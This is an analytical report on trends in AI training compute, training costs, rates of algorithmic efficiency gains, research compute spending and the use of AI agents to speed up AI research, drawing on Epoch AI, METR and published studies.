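Epoch AI found similar trends when it used the five or fifteen largest models at a time instead of ten. The biggest difference was in the number of chips, which accounted for 48% of growth among the top five and 40% among the top ten, so the largest developers may have relied more on bigger clusters. Starting the analysis in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the estimated growth in chip speed from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year. Modelling chip speed as rising in steps instead of smoothly did not significantly change its estimated growth rate.

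Missing data are a bigger weakness. Developers often disclose the type of chip but not the number, or the number but not how long the run took, so each of the three trends comes from a different set of models. Multiplying the three rates gives 3.65-fold growth a year, but training compute in the same dataset grew 4.17-fold. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold, statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate of 4.17. The shortfall probably comes from gaps in the data rather than a missing cause.

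Rising utilisation is the most obvious candidate for a fourth cause. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models, among which utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year. That would account for about 7% of compute growth, with a range from zero to 12%. Better utilisation saves money by getting more compute from the same chips, but the effect is too small to change the overall picture.

Run length cannot keep growing for long. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer would do better to start later. On current trends, runs will reach that limit around 2027, give or take about two years. After that, developers who want to keep up the same growth in compute would have to add chips faster,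 which takes more money up front.

### What the cost figures leave out

All the costs so far are for final training runs, and developing a model costs a good deal more. Cottier and colleagues estimated the fuller development costs of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Pay for researchers and engineers made up 29–49% of the development cost including company shares, and 19–33% without them. They estimated that experiments and other supporting work bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Including this work raised the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4 from about $40 million to $90 million.

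Staff costs seem to have grown roughly in step with hardware costs, so their share of the total changed little. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4. The staff figures are rough because the researchers had to guess how much of each contributor's time went into the model. Even the fuller estimates exclude the cost of the data centre building and of acquiring training data.

The compute estimates have a different problem, the growing secrecy of leading developers. When a developer publishes neither its compute nor its hardware, Epoch AI may work from news reports or satellite images, or infer the compute from test scores by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. Epoch AI gives each record one of three confidence levels, described in *Estimation*, the guide to its methods. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within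 a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31. The GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because it rests on second-hand reports.

For one OpenAI run at a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. The true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range is wide because outsiders know little about the run.

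Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 cost $490 million is less certain than the agreement between its amortised and rental methods suggests. Both methods start from the same estimate of 246 million H100-hours, which relies on vague public statements by xAI and assumptions about how far it scaled up from its previous model. If those hours and the compute estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are both right, the chips reached about 57% of their peak speed, more than the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical. The rental estimate also changes with market prices. At October 2026 transaction prices of $2.74 an hour, the same compute would cost about $670 million.

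Errors in chip-hours distort the split between budgets and prices less than errors in chip prices do. Chip-hour errors change cost and compute by the same proportion, while price errors change only cost. If xAI had used only a third of the estimated chip-hours, Grok 4's cost and compute would both fall by two-thirds, but the share of growth since GPT-3 that came from budgets would drop only from 75% to 70%.

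There is less evidence about the most recent runs. In mid-2026, a year after the model's release, Epoch AI's overview of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run by December 2026 would use about ten times as much as Grok 4, or around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no public estimate confirms a run of that size.

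## How fast do better algorithms and data cut the compute a model needs?

Better algorithms and data probably cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability several-fold each year, though the main estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. Part of that spread comes from poor evidence, and the rest from researchers using "algorithmic progress" to mean different things, from tuning a small model of fixed size to matching a rival's model with every shortcut available.

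### Two ways to estimate the rate

The more direct method starts with a level of capability, such as a score on a standard test. A researcher selects the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier one, then plots the logarithm of their training compute against release date. The slope of a straight line through these points gives the rate at which the compute needed to reach that level falls. If the lowest training compute at some level was 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 10²³ FLOP the next, efficiency at that level rose tenfold in a year.

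This method needs no theory of how compute turns into capability, but it assumes that the compute estimates are accurate, that the test is equally fair to old and new models, and that the earliest model at each level was reasonably efficient for its time. Each line is fitted to only a handful of models, so one unusual pair can produce an absurd slope. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a line through those two models implies an improvement of 5¹² a year, or more than 200 million-fold.

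The other method fits a statistical model to many AI models at once. One simple version is:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. Researchers estimate k from a family of models that differ only in size. They then use k to calculate b for every other model and measure how fast b rises. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

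Fitting a formula makes better use of scarce data, but the answer depends on the formula. This one assumes k is the same for every model at every scale. Compute and algorithms have improved together, so if k is wrong, some of the effect of one is attributed to the other. Some versions also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times the true one.

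### Estimates from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year

For some time, the standard estimate was that better algorithms cut the compute a language model needs threefold a year. It comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted a scaling law with steadily improving algorithms to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is about 2.7-fold a year. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval for the annual rate to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still takes its figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 study. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training and uses data from before developers began to release reasoning models, so it is best treated as a historical estimate.

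More recent estimates are mostly higher. Most tests become too easy for new models within a year or two, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale. A model's expected score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty. Frontier models have improved by about 0.55 units a year on this scale.

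To separate algorithms from compute, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so compute requirements fell by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about sixfold a year. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the estimated rate a lot. For the Llama 2 family, k was 0.20 and the rate was fourfold, while for Llama 3.1, k was 0.12 and the rate was twentyfold. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differed. After accounting for all the uncertainty, they could say only that the rate was between 1-fold and 50-fold.

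The highest of the main estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, Scher fitted a line to the 2023–2025 models that reached that score with the least compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold on an average that gave more weight to scores with more data. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

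In February 2026 Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 and *Rosetta Stone* studies, reviewed the field for Epoch AI and found results from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His best guess was tenfold a year, counting both pre-training and post-training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. He described the evidence as shoddy and expected his guess to change.

One comparison behind that guess relies on few assumptions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The MMLU scores of other GPT models show how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to catch up, which implies efficiency gains of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. This may overstate the gains, because the compute figure for gpt-oss-20b would leave out the compute used for any larger model that helped produce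 its training data.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a low-end estimate based on records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model of at most 124 million parameters to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest fixes the training data and the approximate size of the model, and every record is fully documented. The best entries now need about a thirtieth of the FLOP used by the contest's baseline, a copy of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Spread over the seven years to 2026, that is a 1.6-fold reduction a year. Some of the tricks work only at that size or exploit the contest's rules, and the contest excludes better data and the benefits of scale.

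| Source | Period | What it measures | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for a given prediction error | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | To 2025 | Compute for a given capability score, without distilled models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Least compute for a given index score, by any method | 16× (median), 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200× around a forecast of 20× |
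| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | Recent years | All training compute, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | FLOP for a small model with fixed data | 1.6× | None given |

Tadepalli combined four of the estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, but the range is still wide, from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. One of the four counts only gains that do not depend on a model's scale, and it comes to 9% a year. Another measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a rate of around threefold for running a model, which matches the older training figure but describes a different quantity.

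### Matching a capability is faster than advancing the frontier

Scher's estimate applies to developers catching up with an existing model. They know that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and can train on the stronger model's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models that they knew to be distilled, to measure what better methods do for a developer who has no stronger model to learn from. Including distilled models makes sense for estimating how soon others can afford a capability, but the resulting rate is weak evidence of how fast the frontier would move if compute stayed constant.

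Catch-up also looks faster when the first model to reach a level used more compute than it needed. At one of Scher's levels, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute. The line for that level falls almost 30,000-fold a year, much faster than algorithms improved. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25-fold instead of nearly 60-fold. The median of 16-fold is a better summary because it hardly depends on such cases.

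Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that fast catch-up does happen. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year. However, most of the advantage came from reasoning at length before answering. Without post-training, the two models performed similarly. The newer one was also more expensive to run on the same tests because it wrote much more, so extra compute for inference offset part of the saving in training.

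### Better data or better algorithms?

A tenfold annual gain is hard to explain by algorithms alone. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, it would compound to a gain of about a million times. DeepSeek-V3 has a more efficient design, but as Ho noted for Epoch AI, the two models do not look a million times different. He thinks better data and inventions that help more at larger scale were both important, but he is not sure they account for the whole gain.

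Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, attributes most of the efficiency gains to better data. Developers once trained models on loosely filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily, pay experts to write examples and generate synthetic text for the tasks the model should perform. Companies that supply such data have billions of dollars in revenue, which would be unlikely if the data did not help. Millidge also thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, through reinforcement learning (training with rewards), changes to model design and a new training method called Muon.

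Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, used experiments to try to separate the effects of better data from those of better model recipes. They upgraded the model recipe from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model with better training methods and many small design changes. They upgraded the training text from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that an automated filter selects for its effect on performance. Data accounted for most of the progress, though Patel and Han say it would be naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

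Gundlach doubts that better text is the main reason. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times over, roughly 100 billion tokens in all. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, later matched the largest GPT-2 on one test with fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text. But much of that saving came from not repeating the text and from choosing a better balance between data and model size. Gundlach suspects that better text alone, at a fixed model size, gave a 2-fold to 4-fold saving.

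### What made GPT-2 600 times cheaper

Karpathy's newer project, nanochat, shows that the total cost of training a model to match GPT-2 fell almost 600-fold in seven years. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour for each device. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100 chips, at a cost of $73.

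*The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress* (Byrnes, 2026) splits the compute saving into four factors. The right-hand columns below convert them into annual rates and shares of the total on a log scale.

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× | 25% |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× | 14% |
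| Better data | 8× | 1.35× | 33% |
| Together | 600× | 2.49× | 100% |

Only the total and the hardware factor are based on data. Byrnes chose plausible values for the other three that make the product match the total, and he says he has no experience training language models. The data factor may also be larger here than on other measures, because nanochat was trained on educational text and knowledge helps on the tests.

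Gundlach puts the hardware improvement at about 11-fold, from $8 an hour for 420 trillion FLOP/s to $3.44 an hour for 1,979 trillion. But the H100 reaches 1,979 trillion only with 8-bit numbers. Its 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s is a fairer comparison with the older device and gives a 5.5-fold improvement, close to Byrnes's figure.

Better use of the hardware raises utilisation, so it counts towards FLOP per dollar. Multiplying it by the gain from cheaper hardware gives a 15-fold gain in seven years, or 1.47-fold a year, close to the 1.43-fold a year that trends in training cost and compute imply. Algorithms and data together give a 40-fold gain, or 1.7-fold a year. That is well below most estimates for larger models, but GPT-2 is small by current standards, and matching it didn't require distillation or long reasoning.

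Mixing up these categories can inflate companies' estimates of their own progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic gains were about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that part of this is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers work to bring it back to 60%. They might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although each chip does only what it did before. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms have contributed less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and the later correction to the balance between data and model size.

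### Ideas that pay more at larger scale

Some of the measured progress may come from old ideas that become more valuable as training runs get bigger. The best evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find which inventions produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023.

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. In a small modern Transformer, they replaced each of several improvements with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than half. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold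 because their benefits overlap. Generous allowances for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a gap of nearly 300-fold.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million and 29 million parameters. A power law fitted each design closely:

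Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

L is the prediction error, C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no amount of training removes. The compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two amounts of compute, therefore grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies this advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody improves the Transformer.

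A correction to scaling practice had a similar effect. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to add parameters. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. The earlier approach wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones, so correcting it saved more as budgets grew.

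The fitted curves, extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, give a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year over eleven years. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. An earlier version of the study gave 6,930-fold and 2.23-fold a year, figures that other authors still quote. On a log scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gain. Ho and colleagues, who assumed that its advantage did not depend on scale, had credited it with about 20%.

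Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion extrapolates them by about five orders of magnitude. When the researchers made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the error they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Over eleven years, that is 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year, so the annual rate varies less than the total. A bigger risk is that the curves bend beyond the range of the experiments. The researchers also had little published work to guide them in tuning large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

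If scale does matter this much, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of developers who train ever larger Transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. The models' efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Both figures are correct, and the developers need no new ideas to achieve them.

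The effect also means that small developers have gained less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the study finds only about a 20-fold improvement in more than a decade, less than chips improved over a similar period.

Scale cannot be the whole explanation either. Ho points out that capabilities kept rising through 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. The experiments also leave out post-training, which gave the first reasoning models gains on some tests equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training compute.

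### Large differences between developers

Developers differ in how well they use their compute, which an average rate doesn't show. Mertens and colleagues also expressed their results as multiples of compute, and found that models from late 2024 and early 2025 scored as if they had 7.5 times the compute of similar models from late 2022 and 2023. The periods' midpoints are about 20 months apart, so the shared gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year.

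The regression results suggest that almost all of this gain came early, because the estimated advantage for models from late 2023 to mid-2024 is practically the same as for the later group. The estimates are imprecise, though, and may miss some later progress. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain over the whole period was only about 2.2-fold, and the estimate is also consistent with no gain.

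Differences between companies were larger. Relative to small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times. Microsoft is known for training its small Phi models on synthetic data, so some of its lead probably reflects the larger models that generated that data. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile. Because the spread is so wide, the choice of models for a trend line can easily affect the result more than a year of progress does.

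Raw compute still matters far more than these differences at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, training compute rose about 5,000-fold, and scale explains 80–90% of the performance of the top models. The exact figure depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used only as much as Grok 4, the contribution of scale to the improvement, which the study measures in log-odds, would fall from 2.9 to about 2.2, still three times the contribution of shared algorithmic progress. The apparent inefficiency of GPT-4.5 would also shrink by more than half, which suggests that some of it comes from the compute estimate.

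### Dividing progress three ways

Spending on frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and FLOP per dollar about 1.43-fold. Multiplying these by the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency gives the growth of effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, for example, effective compute grows 3.5 × 1.43 × 3 = 15-fold a year. On a log scale, bigger budgets account for ln 3.5 / ln 15, or 46%, of that growth.

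| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Bigger budgets | Cheaper compute | Better algorithms and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 8× | 60% | 17% | 23% |
| 3× | 15× | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 10× | 50× | 32% | 9% | 59% |

Cheaper compute contributes least in every row. Algorithms contribute more than budgets if efficiency improves faster than spending, which grows 3.5-fold a year, and estimates fall both above and below that rate. Ho's interval of 2-fold to 50-fold a year would put the budget share at 54% at the low end and 23% at the high end.

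Two other calculations fall near the middle. *Recent and Forecasted Rates of Software and Hardware* combines a software rate of 6.3-fold with compute growth of 4.5-fold, which gives software 55% of the total. On the capability scale used by Ho, Denain and colleagues, better algorithms and data would have raised the frontier by about 0.3 units a year with no extra compute, or roughly 55% of the actual growth of 0.55 units. The agreement is encouraging, but these calculations share much of their data and assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

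Dropping that assumption moves credit back towards budgets. If algorithmic efficiency improves 2.1-fold a year, the simple split gives budgets 53% of the credit. But in the LSTM comparison, efficiency rises 63% a year because training runs get bigger. If that part is credited to extra compute, and budgets get their usual 78% of the credit for compute, their share rises to about 69%. This is an illustration, since it applies a rate from small experiments to the largest models, but it shows that a high measured rate of algorithmic progress does not by itself make budgets unimportant.

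The uncertainty matters more for how long a capability stays expensive. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year and compute gets cheaper at its recent rate, a run that costs $500 million today would cost $5 million after about five and a half years. With threefold yearly efficiency gains it would take a little over three years, and with tenfold gains less than two. The catch-up rate is the right one to use here because a latecomer can use every shortcut, so the faster end of the range deserves more weight than in the three-way split.

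*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year for how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. At the slow end, a hundredfold reduction for a dangerous capability takes more than four years. At the fast end, it takes about 13 months, which is less time than many governments need to pass a law.

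## Do bigger budgets also buy better algorithms?

Bigger budgets do buy better algorithms, to a considerable extent. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which use the same chips as training, and in 2026 they have also begun to hand much of the work to AI agents. In the three-way split of progress, all the resulting gains are counted under algorithms and data. Counting research compute as spending instead raises the budget share from 46% to about 60% in the split that assumes threefold yearly efficiency gains. Including researchers' pay and the cost of agents would raise it above 80%.

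### What research compute pays for

Final training runs take up a small part of what developers spend on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The Chinese companies disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figure is Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024.

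| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a company commits to a large run, and models that it never releases. Research compute therefore costs between four and ten times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.2 to 4, but they counted only the work behind particular models, while these figures cover all of the companies' work.

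Denain and Wu priced each released model's training compute at rents of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, because companies spend the money months before a release. The results are rough. One video model, MiniMax's Hailuo 02, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo family MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. This lower figure is an underestimate, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's figure covers only the computing services it bought from others, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

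The shares are also measured in dollars. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, for example between runs or after a failed job, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

Denain and Wu expected the companies to differ. A frontier developer has to run many experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. A company that is catching up can skip many of them by learning from the leaders, so it should be able to put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this account, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for distillation. Z.ai does not fit, because the share of its compute that goes to final runs is close to OpenAI's. Data from three companies, with wide error margins, aren't enough to settle the question, but they do show that OpenAI isn't the only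 company that spends heavily on research compute.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Much of a lab's research spending could go on ideas that fail, so a large research bill does not prove that good ideas are expensive. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from their predecessors. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper and added up the FLOP of every model the researchers had trained, including those for side experiments. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips they used.

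The Transformer needed about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight P100 chips, which together are less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The entry that needed the most compute, a 2024 method for training models to predict several tokens at once, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, almost 10,000 times as much. That is still less than a thousandth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of FLOP. Most are faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that the result was as good. Some still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's training across chips to save memory, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

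Among the other 27, the FLOP needed grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Barnett estimated that FLOP per dollar improved about 1.3-fold a year, so the dollar cost of the experiments behind an innovation roughly doubled each year. The cost of frontier training runs grew faster, so a typical published innovation has become cheaper relative to the models that use it.

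Barnett used the list to estimate how many of the innovations a government cap on researchers' compute would have ruled out. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers could also adapt to a cap by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones earlier or leaving their chips running for longer. On current trends, however, the median expensive innovation would need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress, although they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what frontier training used in 2025.

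The finding that half of the innovations would survive a cap is an average over eleven years, and it is a poor guide to the effect of a cap today. A cap of 10²² FLOP, several times GPT-2's compute, would have allowed 23 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 but only one of the eight from 2024. Some of that drop may be because researchers with more chips run bigger tests, whether or not they need to. The hardware result is an even weaker guide, since Barnett found chip speeds for only 23 innovations, none of them from 2024.

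### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett's figures describe successful, published experiments. They leave out failed attempts, early exploration and most of the later testing of whether an idea still helps in a much larger model. They also leave out post-training and everything that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret.

We can estimate the size of the omission by comparing costs. The experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Repeating them on H100-class chips would cost $2 million to $8 million, at the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute, excluding final training runs, which is more than 500 times as much.

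The implications of that gap depend on how OpenAI spent the money. If most of it went on failures and on repeating known methods at scale, a disciplined researcher with fewer chips could have avoided much of that spending. If it went on innovations that only work, or only show their value, in large models, a researcher with a small budget could not have found them. Some of the money also bought things other than algorithms, such as synthetic data.

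One example suggests that secret innovations matter a lot. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a much larger step forward than its predecessors, and the company credited the gains it could identify to human research that it would not describe, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Outsiders can't tell how much compute that research took. Greater training compute probably contributed to the gains too, so it is also uncertain how much the research contributed.

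The catalogue does support the narrower conclusion that a developer content to stay some way behind the frontier can go far without a large research budget. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were among the best open-weight models of their time, and their developers built them largely from methods that were cheap to discover. The published record can't show whether the frontier itself could have advanced that way.

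### Buying research with AI agents

Money has always bought research labour through salaries, but hiring is slow. AI agents let a developer turn compute into research labour directly.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of agent output a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that would be more than $150,000, about the size of a good salary. At the 90th percentile, researchers were using more than $7,000 a day. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation, whereas before June they had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

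*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. In October 2026, Emberson analysed OpenAI's figures for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and found that use had recently been doubling about once a month. That rate would take $600 a day to about $2.5 million within a year, so growth must slow down. Daily spending per researcher had been almost flat until late July, when it began to rise steeply. Willison (2026), a software developer, guesses that this was when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, researchers spent more because the agents had become more useful.

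Customer prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, and tokens are an input, so neither figure measures research output. The agents' success also varies by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports from a later OpenAI study that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users.

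Faster work does not necessarily mean faster progress. To find out whether it did at Anthropic, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and headcount. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

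The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep competitors from learning from it, so outsiders cannot check the 80%.

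### Does compute limit discovery?

Some people think compute limits the discovery of algorithms because researchers have to test their ideas, and small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Conversely, Ho writes for Epoch AI that training with human feedback and training models to reason would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, though both became very important in larger models. On this view, even a brilliant researcher with few chips would discard good ideas and keep bad ones.

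OpenAI's experience supports this. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August 2026 it restricted experiments on its strongest models, the Astra class, to more secure environments. The chips allocated to those experiments fell by 59% the following week, but researchers moved other work onto the hardware, which offset about 85% of the drop. They filled the freed chips so quickly that OpenAI must have more experiments waiting than it can run.

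Researchers may still find ways around the limit. Half of Barnett's innovations needed very little compute, and scarcity may push researchers towards ideas that need little compute to test. Ho lists other possibilities: a design that scales so well that it helps even without larger runs, many small gains that do not depend on scale, or better training data. He thinks the first two are probably hard, because human researchers would otherwise have found more of them, but admits that a very large number of capable AI researchers might do better. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic can keep adding chips, so this does not show what would happen if it could not.

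A simple formula makes the disagreement more precise. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If agents increased research labour tenfold and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If a regulator halved research compute and labour stayed the same, progress would slow by about 27%. In this model, more labour can always make up for less compute. If the two are closer complements than the formula assumes, as the evidence on large-scale tests suggests, extra agents would speed up progress less and a compute limit would slow it more.

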